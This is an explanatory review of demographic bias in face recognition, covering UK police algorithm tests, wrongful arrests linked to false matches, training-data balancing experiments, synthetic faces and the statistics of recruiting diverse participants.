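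Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but shifted the disparity to missed matches. The rate of correct matches fell to 83.0% for Black men, compared with 99.0% for Asian men. Overall, the differences between Asian, White and Black people at this threshold were statistically significant.

The Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person more than 99% of the time if that person is in the database. In NPL's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups in false positive rates were large. The real database is about 105 times the size of the test database. If it had the same mix of people and the formula above applied, an overall false positive rate of 0.2%, which NPL measured at a threshold of 0.85, would rise to about 19%. This is only a rough extrapolation, because the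 real database's custody photographs are not balanced by group.

The people at risk are those whose photographs are in the database, since a false match makes one of them a candidate suspect. NPL estimated that if searches followed the make-up of arrests, Black women would make up 9% of the false top candidates and White men 29%, at a threshold of 0.70. It concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That is true of the totals, but relative to arrests the burden still falls far more heavily on Black women, who account for only about 1% of the arrests NPL used, compared with about 69% for White men.

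Cognitec responded that police were using an old version, that upgrades up to the current 5.9 had significantly reduced bias, and that it had completely replaced the part that finds the face in a picture. This is plausible, but NPL tested 5.5 because that was the version in use. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* cites documents, seen by the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, which show that officials in policing had known of the bias for over a year. Police forces had successfully lobbied against a measure to reduce it, complaining that the more accurate setting yielded fewer potential suspects. The UK data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only about a week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), and called this disappointing.

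### The replacement software and live cameras

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same photographs, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and returned no matches for people who were not, at every threshold between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale.

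Differences appeared only outside that range. At a threshold of 2010, the overall false positive rate was 5%, and rates differed significantly only by age. They ranged from 2.8% for people aged 42 to 76 to 8.2% for those in their twenties. The Cognitec software had large gaps between ethnic groups at a lower overall false positive rate. At a very strict threshold of 7727, the new algorithm found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of White and 92.5% of Black people, but only 90.2% of Black women.

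A perfect score on 401 people does not rule out rare errors. The test included 60 Black women and roughly 590 searches for them when they were not in the database. Zero errors in 590 independent searches is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%. If searches for the same woman tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is closer to 5%. The photographs were also good, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, which doorbell footage seldom provides. Even so, the new algorithm did much better than the old one on the same pictures, so anatomy alone is unlikely to explain the old one's gaps. It is unknown whether Idemia had more varied training data, a better model or both.

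Police also use live cameras, which compare passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test of one such system on video of the same cohort walking past cameras in London streets. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the system recognised 89% of people on the watchlist. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, about one in 5,700 people who were not on it set off a false alert. The recognition rate ranged from 86% for White men to 94% for Black men, a difference that was not statistically significant. It varied slightly more by street and day, from 84% to 93%.

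NPL judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55, partly because there were so few false alerts to compare. Even with a watchlist of 180,000, only three of the 401 people set one off: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. Since 58% of the cohort were not White, all three would be non-White about one time in five if false alerts were equally likely for everyone. NPL judged the system not equitable at a threshold of 50. The differences in false alerts between groups were significant at that setting, and with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the rate for the worst-affected group exceeded the limit of one per 1,000 people suggested in police guidance.

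Essex Police has paused its live facial recognition cameras over this kind of difference. Academics found that the system was "significantly more likely" to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups, Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force paused the cameras after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks. Among people on the watchlist, a higher identification rate means that the system misses fewer Black people, so the other groups have the higher error rate. The police will still stop wanted Black people more reliably than wanted White people. A higher identification rate does not by itself mean a higher false alert rate.

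### FHIBE's results on existing models

NPL's categories include only three ethnic groups, and the oldest age band starts at 42. FHIBE, Sony AI's dataset for testing fairness, has far more detailed labels. Its images came from consenting participants in 81 countries or regions, according to *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* on Scimex. Sony AI published the dataset in November 2025, along with tests of existing models on tasks such as face detection, face verification and answering questions about pictures.

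Lower performance for older people was among the biases that earlier work had not documented, according to Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*. The police tests, in which people over 42 had the fewest false positives, probably differ because they measured a different task and type of error. A detector can miss older faces while a search engine rarely confuses two of them. Results can also vary for the same type of error, as NIST's 2019 study found more false matches among the elderly than among middle-aged adults.

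The tests also covered vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. The error here is a stereotyped or insulting answer, and there is no match threshold. For example, models associated long hair with "she". *Sony AI launches world's first ethical bias benchmark for AI images* (Dataconomy, 2025) reports that, when asked what crimes a pictured person might have committed, the models gave toxic answers more often about people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he/him/his". More pictures of a group would not obviously fix this, because a model can learn such associations from captions even when it has plenty of pictures.

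FHIBE is better at showing where a system fails than why. Its labels cover lighting, camera settings and distance as well as demographic traits, so a developer can check whether a gap between groups persists under similar conditions. But most of its narrowest demographic groups have too few images for a reliable error rate. The tests also don't show how many older people were in the training sets of the models that did badly on older faces.

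### Wrongful arrests

CBS News reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). The Florida man is suing several law enforcement agencies, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, was jailed for about six months, the longest detention among the recent cases. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children. In September 2026 she sued the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

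Lipps is white. In *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the Federation of American Scientists notes that most known cases of mistaken matches and arrests have involved non-white people, but that errors can affect anyone as use grows. Known arrests are a poor measure of the software's error rates because they also depend on whom the police search for, whose photographs they hold and which cases reach the press. The public facts in Lipps's case establish a false match and a failure to check it, but do not include the score, the threshold or the make-up of the training set.

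Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, who he says relied solely on a face recognition match. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case on November 6, 2026, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. The ruling applies to any uncorroborated match, whether or not the software is less accurate for some racial groups. The detective may still win at trial if he can show that he had other evidence.

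The British case closest to the NPL findings is that of Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer from Southampton. In 2026 police arrested him over a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, and held him for nearly ten hours. According to Wilding and Booth in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, the nationally deployed software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage, who Choudhury says looked ten years younger. Choudhury is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police.

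In NPL's test of the Cognitec software at a threshold of 0.75, 15.8% of searches for Asian men returned false positives, compared with 1.6% of searches for White men. If police searches had the same error rates, about nine in ten false matches for Asian men would not have happened at the rate for White men. Bias is therefore a likely contributor to his arrest, but these figures cannot establish the cause of this one match. Attributing the bias to the training data would be a guess, because the test did not cover Cognitec's training set.

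Officers' habits also add to the risk. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of a November 2026 report on these searches by the police inspectorate for England and Wales. Some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence and needs further enquiries. Others uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which makes reliable matches less likely regardless of who was in the training set. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A week before the inspectors' report, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced government plans for a statutory framework and an independent oversight body.

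### Shops, exams and identity checks

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Because of false matches, staff confronted customers, banned some from stores and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. US regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the regulators cited poor safeguards before the system went live and higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. The false positive rates are unusually good evidence of a pattern because they cover many stores. But the comparison is between neighbourhoods, so differences in the stores' cameras, lighting or watchlist pictures could explain some of the gap.

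Exam and identity checks more often fail by not finding a face or not accepting the right one. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, had to shine a lamp on her face so that the exam-monitoring software Proctorio would detect it. In 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination. In 2023, after the university submitted further evidence, the Institute concluded that the software had not disadvantaged her because of her skin colour, though it criticised the university's handling of her complaint. A detection failure that seems clearly due to missing training data may therefore have another cause, and only the system's records can help to determine which.

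In Britain, Uber Eats removed the courier Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black, from its platform after its software repeatedly failed to match his selfies to his profile. He brought a discrimination claim with support from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, and the company settled in 2024. This type of error, a false non-match, could as plausibly have come from poor light on dark skin as from a shortage of Black faces in the training set. Because the case settled, no tribunal had to decide between these explanations.

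## Experiments that change who is in the training set

The 2018 re-test of commercial gender classifiers could not separate the effect of new training data from that of new models. Researchers can isolate the effect of the data by training one model design several times with the same procedure, changing only how many people come from each group, and testing every version on the same images. If a group's errors fall by more than the usual variation between training runs, the change in the data caused the improvement.

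A weakness of this design is that adding Asian people to a training set also adds whatever kind of photograph the dataset has of them.

### Adding people from one group

Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023), in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, studied the choice a company faces after an audit finds that its system does badly on one group. The company can afford to collect a fixed number of new pictures and has to decide whose. The experiment ran as follows:

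1. Train a face verification model on people from a single group, for example 200 African Americans.
2. Add a batch of people from a target group, for example 50 East Asians, and train a new model from scratch.
3. Keep adding batches and retraining. In some runs the target group is the same as the starting group, which shows what extra data does without any new group.
4. Test each model, group by group, on pairs of pictures of people who were not in its training set.

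The experiments used three datasets with race labels. BFW supplied 180 people per group with 25 pictures each, VMER about 400 with 108 each, and BUPT 5,000 with 18 each. The experiments also used three model designs, in case the results held for only one.

Hong and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a pair of pictures of one person gets a higher similarity score than a pair showing two people. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They chose it because it does not depend on a threshold. But they calculated it within each group, so it cannot show whether false match rates differ between groups at a shared threshold.

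Adding people from any group raised the AUC of every group. Adding people from the group with the lowest AUC helped that group significantly more than adding people from any other group, on all three datasets and with all three models. Adding people from the group with the highest AUC widened the gap between groups. On BUPT, the Caucasian group had the highest AUC even when the starting set contained no Caucasian faces, so adding people from a missing group can make a system less equal.

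In VMER, each group gained most from added pictures of its own members, though this advantage shrank as the starting set grew. In BUPT, adding African or Caucasian faces improved recognition of Asian and Indian faces more than adding Asian or Indian faces did. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues had already found this pattern in BUPT in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), and Hong and colleagues built on their code. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over five runs, of models trained on 7,000 people from a single group. Guessing would score about 50%.

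| Training group | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indian | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

Accuracy on African faces dropped most when they were missing from the training data. It was 14 points lower with Caucasian training data than with African data, and it fell to 58.6% with Asian data. Accuracy on Asian faces, by contrast, was higher with a model trained only on Caucasian people than with one trained only on Asian people. This result did not recur with VMER or BFW, so a fault in BUPT's Asian and Indian pictures is a more plausible explanation than Asian faces in general being poor training data for Asian faces.

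Gwilliam and colleagues found that the face fills more of the frame in many of BUPT's Asian and Indian training pictures than in the test pictures, which may explain the pattern. Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison while controlling for this and still found the pattern, so the pictures probably differ in some other way too.

In a 2026 experiment, Moussi and colleagues instead trained a face detector on WIDER-FAIR with one ethnic group left out at a time, keeping the number of training images constant and averaging the results of three runs. Without Black faces in training, the detector found 83.5% of the Black faces in the test set, compared with 85.7% when they left out Asian faces and 86.5% when they left out Indian faces. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces did not visibly reduce detection of the group left out.

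Training data explained two or three percentage points of the shortfall for Black faces. Even with Black people in the training set, the detector found 89% to 92% of the faces in the other groups. More data could still have a larger effect, because the detector was never trained on many Black faces.

### Why equal numbers do not give equal accuracy

To test whether including equal numbers of people from every group would help, Gwilliam and colleagues built 89 training sets from BUPT with different racial mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person. With 1,250 people from each group, one model design still scored higher on Caucasian faces (80.7%) than on Indian (75.3%), African (71.7%) or Asian faces (71.7%). The scores are low partly because the test uses deliberately difficult pairs.

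Training on 2,000 African people and 1,000 from each of the other groups raised accuracy on African faces to 74.5% and barely changed the other scores. The variance between the four scores, which Gwilliam and colleagues used as their measure of bias, fell from 13.5 to 9.4. Accuracy on Asian faces, however, was no better with 2,000 Asian people (71.6%) than with 1,250.

These comparisons are noisy. A mix with 1,417 African people had a variance of 12.2, while a nearly identical one with 1,500 had 8.2, and 83 more people are unlikely to make that much difference. The results support the idea that mixes with more African faces tend to produce more even performance across groups, but they do not identify a best mix. The mix with the lowest variance was 25% African and 75% Asian, with nobody from the other two groups. Few developers would want that training set, and a low variance can mean that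 the system is mediocre for everybody.

Gwilliam and colleagues also compared two ways of adding 12,500 pictures of one group to a training set. Starting with 2,500 people per group and ten pictures of each, they added either five more pictures of everyone in the group or ten pictures each of 1,250 new people. Adding pictures of existing people raised accuracy more in all but one comparison. This suggests asking each participant for more pictures, at least when each has given only a few. It does not apply to an evaluation set, because ten more pictures of one person reveal little about how well a system works on other people.

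For gender, the most thorough test is by Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*. They trained the same network 42 times, once for each combination of two large sets of celebrity photographs, seven mixes of men and women, and three loss functions (the rules that score a model's mistakes during training). Five of the seven mixes ranged from all women to all men, with the number of people and pictures held constant.

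The table gives results for the most accurate combination of dataset and loss function, tested on police photographs of White Americans. Each figure is the share of same-person pairs that the model accepted at a false match rate of one in 100,000.

| Share of women in the training set | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.9% | 97.7% |
| 75% | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
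| 25% | 99.2% | 96.5% |
| 0% | 99.5% | 94.9% |

When the training set had equal numbers of women and men, the model still rejected 2.5% of genuine pairs of women, against 0.8% for men. The gap was smallest when women made up 75% of the training set, and this held on all four test sets for this combination. But raising the share of women from 50% to 75% barely helped women, and the gap shrank mainly because the model became worse at recognising men. Women gained most from the increase from none to 25%, which cut their rejection rate by about a third, from 5.1% to 3.5%.

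Men did best with an all-male training set in 20 of the 24 combinations of dataset, loss function and test set, while women did best with an all-female one in only six. Albiero and colleagues checked whether the training sets differed in ways other than gender. The racial make-up was similar, but the people in the male sets were somewhat older.

They also tried balancing by deletion, which needs no recruitment. One of their datasets had about 59,600 men and 22,500 women, so they removed about 37,000 men. With the best loss function, women's acceptance rate on a difficult set of celebrity pictures and video frames fell from 25.7% to 22.3%, and men's fell from 52.4% to 40.0%. Training on pictures of men had evidently also helped the model recognise women. With the simplest loss function, the same deletion improved accuracy for both, so the value of balance depends partly on the loss function.

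### A formula for the returns on more data

The results so far have three features in common: a group's own pictures help, other groups' pictures help to a varying extent, and the gains shrink. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, put these into one formula for the expected error on a group g:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

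Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the total from all groups. The constants $\sigma_g$ and $\tau_g$ set how much of the error depends on $n_g$ and $n$, and the exponents $p$ and $q$ set how quickly the error falls as they grow. The last term, $\delta_g$, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for instance because the pictures are too dark to read.

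Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, none of them of faces. The closest is a set of photographs of skin lesions, from which a model has to tell malignant ones from benign ones. For patients aged 55 or over, the fit gave an error of $0.61^2 \times n_g^{-0.20}$, with almost no help from younger patients' pictures. For patients under 55 it gave $0.26^2 \times n_g^{-0.13} + 0.61^2 \times n^{-0.3}$, so older patients' pictures helped them too. The remaining error $\delta_g$ was close to zero for both. These values give the following errors, where error means one minus the AUC:

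| Training pictures | Error, 55 and over | Error, under 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 older, 2,000 younger | 10.7% | 6.1% |
| Add 1,500 younger | 10.7% | 5.4% |
| Add 1,500 older instead | 8.1% | 5.6% |

Adding younger patients widens the gap. Adding older patients narrows it and still lowers the error for younger ones, which matches what Hong and colleagues found with faces. In the last row the two groups have 2,000 pictures each, yet the older group's error is still much higher because the constants in its fitted curve are different. Quadrupling the pictures of older patients cut their error by only a quarter. If the curve held far beyond the data, it would take about 13,000 pictures to bring their error down to 5.6%. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading their fitted values so literally, since quite different constants fit the same results almost as well.

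The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget. If $\gamma_g$ is a group's share of the population and the exponent $p$ is the same for all groups, the share of the training set that gives the lowest average error over the whole population is

$$\alpha_g = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}.$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is the same for every group, a group that makes up 10% of the population should get about 19% of the training set. If its $\sigma^2$ is twice that of the majority, it should get about 27%. So even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should recruit a small group well beyond its share of the population.

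A cheaper alternative is to give each picture from a small group more weight during training. In Rolf and colleagues' image experiments, this helped most when the group was very scarce, but it helped less than a better mix of data would have.

Another idea is to fit the formula to a small pilot sample and use it to choose the mix of people for the main collection. In a simulation with book reviews, the mix chosen this way gave a lower error for the worst-served group than either equal numbers or population shares. But the recommended mix was unstable. In the largest simulated collection, the recommended share for one group ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews happened to be in the pilot. A face-data project with a few hundred pilot volunteers could be misled just as badly.

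*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) offers a way to predict which groups are worth the expense. It hypothesises that a group's share of the training data matters more when the model's internal representation already separates the groups, and matters little when they overlap. The paper gives a proof under certain assumptions and supporting results from several datasets and models. The hypothesis might explain why a detector could still find Indian faces after they were removed from its training set. The paper also warns that estimates of separation from small samples are unreliable, and that people could misuse the finding as an excuse not to invest in data on marginalised groups.

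### Exposure, hair, similarity and model design

Training on equal numbers from each group would produce equal accuracy only if the groups' pictures were equally informative and equally easy to match. Several studies have investigated why they are not.

Exposure is the best-supported candidate explanation. *Review of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025) summarises experiments in which pictures that were too dark or too bright produced more false matches, and a large difference in brightness between two pictures of the same person lowered their similarity score. In another experiment, better image quality reduced the gap between results for African Americans and White Americans. Tests of 158 recognition systems linked darker skin, measured by how much light it reflects, to lower accuracy.

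Much of this evidence concerns pictures given to a finished system, but exposure also matters when assembling a training set. Kotwal and Marcel cite Wu and Bowyer, who concluded that matching the number of people and pictures across groups is not enough, and that dataset builders should also consider brightness and head pose. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025), a study of how brightness affects matching, goes further and says that demographic balance in training data does not appear to be an effective way to equalize accuracy. That is a fair reading of the gender results, but it overstates the case for race, since Hong and colleagues consistently narrowed the gap by adding training data from the worst-served group.

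The evidence on hair and makeup is mixed. Long hair can cover part of a face, and makeup can change its appearance from one picture to the next. Albiero and colleagues report that when they controlled for makeup, hair over the forehead, head pose and expression in an earlier study, men's same-person and different-person scores were still further apart than women's. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites later work in which hairstyle and differences between regions of the face contributed to gaps. Both findings could be true if hair explains part of the gender gap and something else explains the rest.

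Similarity within a group may be one of the other causes. Several studies found that models place women's faces closer together than men's, which makes false matches between women more likely. Anatomy could contribute to this, but training data also affects it. When Hong and colleagues added people from a group to the training set, the model separated that group's faces better, and its AUC rose with the separation. More data may therefore shrink even a gap that comes directly from similarity within a group.

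Model design can reverse the direction of a bias. In *Fairer Datasets for Advancing Responsible AI Systems*, Jaiswal (2025) describes tests in which the same dataset revealed a bias against one gender in one model and against the other gender in another. Two datasets could also give opposite results for a single model, so a gap on one benchmark is weak evidence about a system overall. Some researchers now start with balanced data and work on the model. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), for example, trains on BUPT's 28,000 people, with equal numbers from each ethnic group, and alters the loss function.

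Kotwal and Marcel conclude from the literature that unbalanced training data contributes to bias but is not its only cause, and that balancing the data improves fairness but does not eliminate bias. They cite an earlier study in which error rates for African faces were nearly twice those for Caucasian faces, even with race-balanced training data. The researchers suspected that some ethnic groups are inherently harder to recognise. Hong and colleagues caution against this explanation, since differences in the pictures could produce the same result. Their caution seems right, given how much results for the same racial groups differed between BUPT and VMER.

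### Synthetic faces in place of missing people

If a group is missing from a dataset, a developer could try generating its faces by computer instead of recruiting people. This would avoid the cost of recruitment and some of the privacy problems of scraping, and the developer could choose any mix of ages, genders and ethnicities.

Fournier-Montgieux, Soumm and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Fairer Face Recognition Datasets*, tested the effect of balancing a training set using DCFace, an existing face generator. They generated 10,000 imaginary people with 50 pictures each, first without controls and then with balanced ethnicity, gender, age and head pose. They trained the same network on each version and on CASIA, a similar-sized set of real celebrity pictures. To avoid inflating the models' scores, they focused the evaluation on pairs of pictures that shared the same gender, age group and ethnicity.

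Balancing reduced the differences in false matches between ethnic groups without lowering average accuracy, which was 84.15% with all the controls and 83.98% without them. But the network trained on real pictures reached 92.07% and scored higher on all seven test sets, even though the real dataset was far from balanced. DCFace also still depends on real faces, because it uses CASIA's pictures to vary the pose and style of the people it generates.

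*Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review, found much the same over a wider range of synthetic datasets. Models trained on most of them were less accurate than models trained on real data for all four ethnic groups in a standard test, though VariFace beat CASIA, a real dataset. Whether trained on real or synthetic data, models were still most accurate on Caucasian faces. Those trained on synthetic data usually did worst on African faces, the group for which accuracy fell most when it was left out of BUPT.

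In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to invent identities with a chosen race, age and gender, then used it to make 500,000 pictures of 10,000 imaginary people, with the groups in equal proportions. A recognition model trained on these pictures had an accuracy gap of 4.3 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups on BFW, compared with 6.8 and 8.7 points for models trained on two other synthetic datasets.

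Their other main measure divides a group's rate of wrongly rejected pairs by the overall rate, so 1 means parity. The worst ratio, averaged over five common tests, was 1.10, compared with 1.28 and 1.53. However, this ratio can improve when a model gets worse. A model that wrongly rejects 10% of pairs overall and 13% in the worst-served group has a ratio of 1.3. One that wrongly rejects 40% overall and 44% in the worst-served group has a better ratio of 1.1, even though it makes more errors for everyone and has a wider gap in percentage points. Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that their model had lower overall accuracy. They also used a larger network than one of the competing models and more pictures, so balance may not account for all of the difference.

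The generator's results for rare groups are the most direct evidence on whether synthetic faces can replace missing people. It had learned from about 50,000 real faces in existing, skewed datasets. When Karpukhin and colleagues asked for combinations of race and age that were rare in those datasets, the generator more often produced people who closely resembled one another. They had to discard many of these synthetic people, which made the age mix less even. A synthetic group of 1,000 people can therefore be much less varied than 1,000 recruits. Karpukhin and colleagues say that their method guarantees balanced labels, but that the variety within each group depends on what the underlying generators can produce.

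Synthetic data can also raise accuracy without affecting fairness. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) used generated pictures to teach models to recognise small, blurred faces. Accuracy improved, but the false match rate stayed highest for African faces and lowest for Caucasian ones. The pictures were meant to supply missing image conditions, not to fill gaps in who was represented.

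Generated faces may be more useful for testing. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) measured false match rates for different groups with synthetic faces and then with real ones. In one system, the groups ranked in the same order on both. On the real faces, the rate was 2.5 times that of the median group for Indian people and 0.3 times for White people. The correlation between the synthetic and real rankings was 0.75 for good pictures (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.93) and 0.57 for pictures that imitated security-camera stills. A developer could use such a test to decide which groups to recruit first, but the interval is too wide for the test to replace error rates measured on real people.

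## How recruitment decides who ends up in the sample

Face generators produce the least variety for the combinations of race and age that existing datasets lack, so a developer who needs people from those groups still has to recruit them. Walk-up recruitment can reach people other than students, but how well it does so depends on who walks past and how many people from each group drop out before giving a usable picture.

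### From passer-by to usable image

Picture a recruitment stand in a busy public place. Some visitors stop and most do not. Some of those who stop agree to give an image, and some of those images are too dark or blurred to use. A group's share of the finished sample is its share of visitors times its rates of stopping, consenting and yielding a usable image, divided by the same product summed over all groups:

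$$\text{share}_g = \frac{v_g\, s_g\, c_g\, u_g}{\sum_h v_h\, s_h\, c_h\, u_h}$$

Here $v_g$ is group g's share of visitors, and $s_g$, $c_g$ and $u_g$ are its rates of stopping, consenting and yielding a usable image. The table follows 10,000 visitors, 20% of them from group B, through an invented example.

| Stage | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Stop at the stand | 800 (10%) | 100 (5%) |
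| Consent | 640 (80%) | 60 (60%) |
| Give a usable image | 608 (95%) | 51 (85%) |

Group B makes up 51 of the 659 participants, or about 7.7%. At that rate, a developer who needs 300 people from Group B would have to recruit about 3,900 people in all, from nearly 59,000 passersby.

The three gaps multiply, so a visitor from B is only about a third as likely as one from A to end up in the sample. Closing only the gap in stopping would raise B's share of the sample the most, to 14.4%, compared with 10.1% for consent and 8.6% for usable images. With no gaps at all, B's share would be 20%, the same as its share of visitors. Moving the stand to a place where half the visitors belong to B would raise its share to 25% even with the same rates, and recruiting the 300 people from B would then take about 1,200 participants instead of 3,900.

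Self-selection skews a sample because people choose whether to stop for a recruiter and whether to consent. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2013) distinguishes this from what it calls exclusion bias, which arises because most of the target population never comes near the recruiters.

### What studies have measured along the chain

*Impact of Financial Incentives on Electronic Health Record–Driven Recruitment of Underrepresented Communities* (Ping, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey invitation sent to 1,200 patients of a St. Louis cancer centre through the hospital's online portal. The survey was fictitious, and the researchers disclosed this to everyone who expressed interest. Historically underrepresented racial and ethnic groups made up about 22% of the centre's catchment area but 17% of eligible patients, who had to have an active portal account.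 Among those invited, 18% of White patients said they were interested, compared with 7% of Black patients and about 13% of the rest. If the invitations had matched the mix of eligible patients, people from the underrepresented groups would have made up about 9% or 10% of the volunteers. The range is approximate because the paper reports the number of interested minority patients as both 50 and 60.

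The visitors at a venue can differ from the wider population even before recruitment begins. *Exploring the awe-some*, a study at Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry, cites the museum's finding that 64% of its guests were White, 12% Latino, 12% Asian and 8% Black. The US population shares used for recruitment goals in *Impact of financial compensation on enrollment and participation* are 59%, 19%, 6% and 14%. At London's Science Museum, about 59% of adults visiting without family were tourists, according to *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception*. Tourists might widen the range of ancestry in a sample, but the museum's rules prevented the researchers from recording ethnicity.

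Researchers' own rules can also exclude people. The Chicago team avoided approaching anyone who wore glasses, because participants had to put on an eye-tracking headset, and it avoided families with small children. Its 31 participants had a mean age under 22. A gaze dataset collected under the same rules would contain no glasses wearers and probably few older people.

Where people are approached also affects how readily they take part. Reichel and Morales (2017), in *Surveying immigrants without sampling frames*, report refusal rates from three Portuguese cities, counting only eligible people who had already agreed to hear what the interviewer wanted. In public spaces, 29% refused in Faro, about 64% in Lisbon and 88% in Setúbal. At nearly all the other types of location, 11% or fewer refused. Compared with census figures, the survey tended to have too many people aged 25 to 34 and too few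 older people, which Reichel and Morales expected because older people spend less time out in public.

Groups seem to differ less in how often they consent. *Barriers in participant recruitment of diverse ethnicities in the state of Kuwait* reports that 10.2% of Arabs refused a telephone invitation, compared with 19.0% of South Asians and 22.1% of Southeast Asians. The widest of these gaps alone would reduce a group from 20% of those invited to about 18% of participants. In *Consent to Specimen Storage and Continuing Studies by Race and Ethnicity*, 99.4% of adults in a US health survey agreed to have their biological samples stored. Asian participants had significantly lower odds of agreeing, but so few people refused that this barely changed the mix. However, these people had already joined the survey, and the most reluctant had probably dropped out before then.

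*A survey of U.S. public perspectives on facial recognition technology* asked 4,048 adults about facial imaging, including its use in health research, and found that demographic factors had no meaningful effect on their answers. Minorities might still be more likely to refuse to provide face images, given their experience of surveillance. The survey is evidence about attitudes, but answering a questionnaire is a smaller step than handing over a photograph.

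Researchers can largely control the last loss, that of people whose pictures turn out to be unusable. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) speculates that photographs of African Americans met passport-photo standards less often because operators do not adjust the lighting to each person's skin tone. It suggests software that checks each picture as the operator takes it, as some iris scanners do. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) cites a study in which poor capture of darker skin caused more false non-matches with some cameras than with others. If a team checks pictures while the visitor is still at the stand, it can retake a bad one instead of losing the person.

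### Finding out who was lost

Recruiters can correct these losses only if they record them. The Science Museum researchers advertised on screens around the building and could not know how many people saw the screens or declined. One solution is the refusal interview. In *Triangulating Differential Nonresponse by Race in a Telephone Survey*, interviewers put five short questions, one of them about race, to 238 women who had declined a study, and 150 answered. Staff at a stand could count passers-by and offer those who decline a card with two questions. The demographics of people who also refuse the card would still be unknown.

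Summary scores can hide a group's shortfall. *weightflow* (2026), which describes software for weighting surveys, defines the R-indicator, a common measure of how evenly people respond, as one minus twice the standard deviation of people's chances of taking part. A value near 1 is good. The invented stand scores 0.96 because hardly anybody takes part, so the chances are all small and cannot differ by much. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, instead propose one minus half the sum of the absolute differences between sample and population shares. If the visitors are the target population, the stand scores 0.88 on this index, which their scale labels "excellent". Yet group B has less than half its proper share, so a plain list of group shares is more informative than either score.

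### Small samples miss small groups by chance

Even if every group took part at the same rate, a small sample could easily miss a small group. If a group makes up 3% of visitors, the chance that 47 randomly chosen visitors include nobody from it is

$$0.97^{47} \approx 0.24.$$

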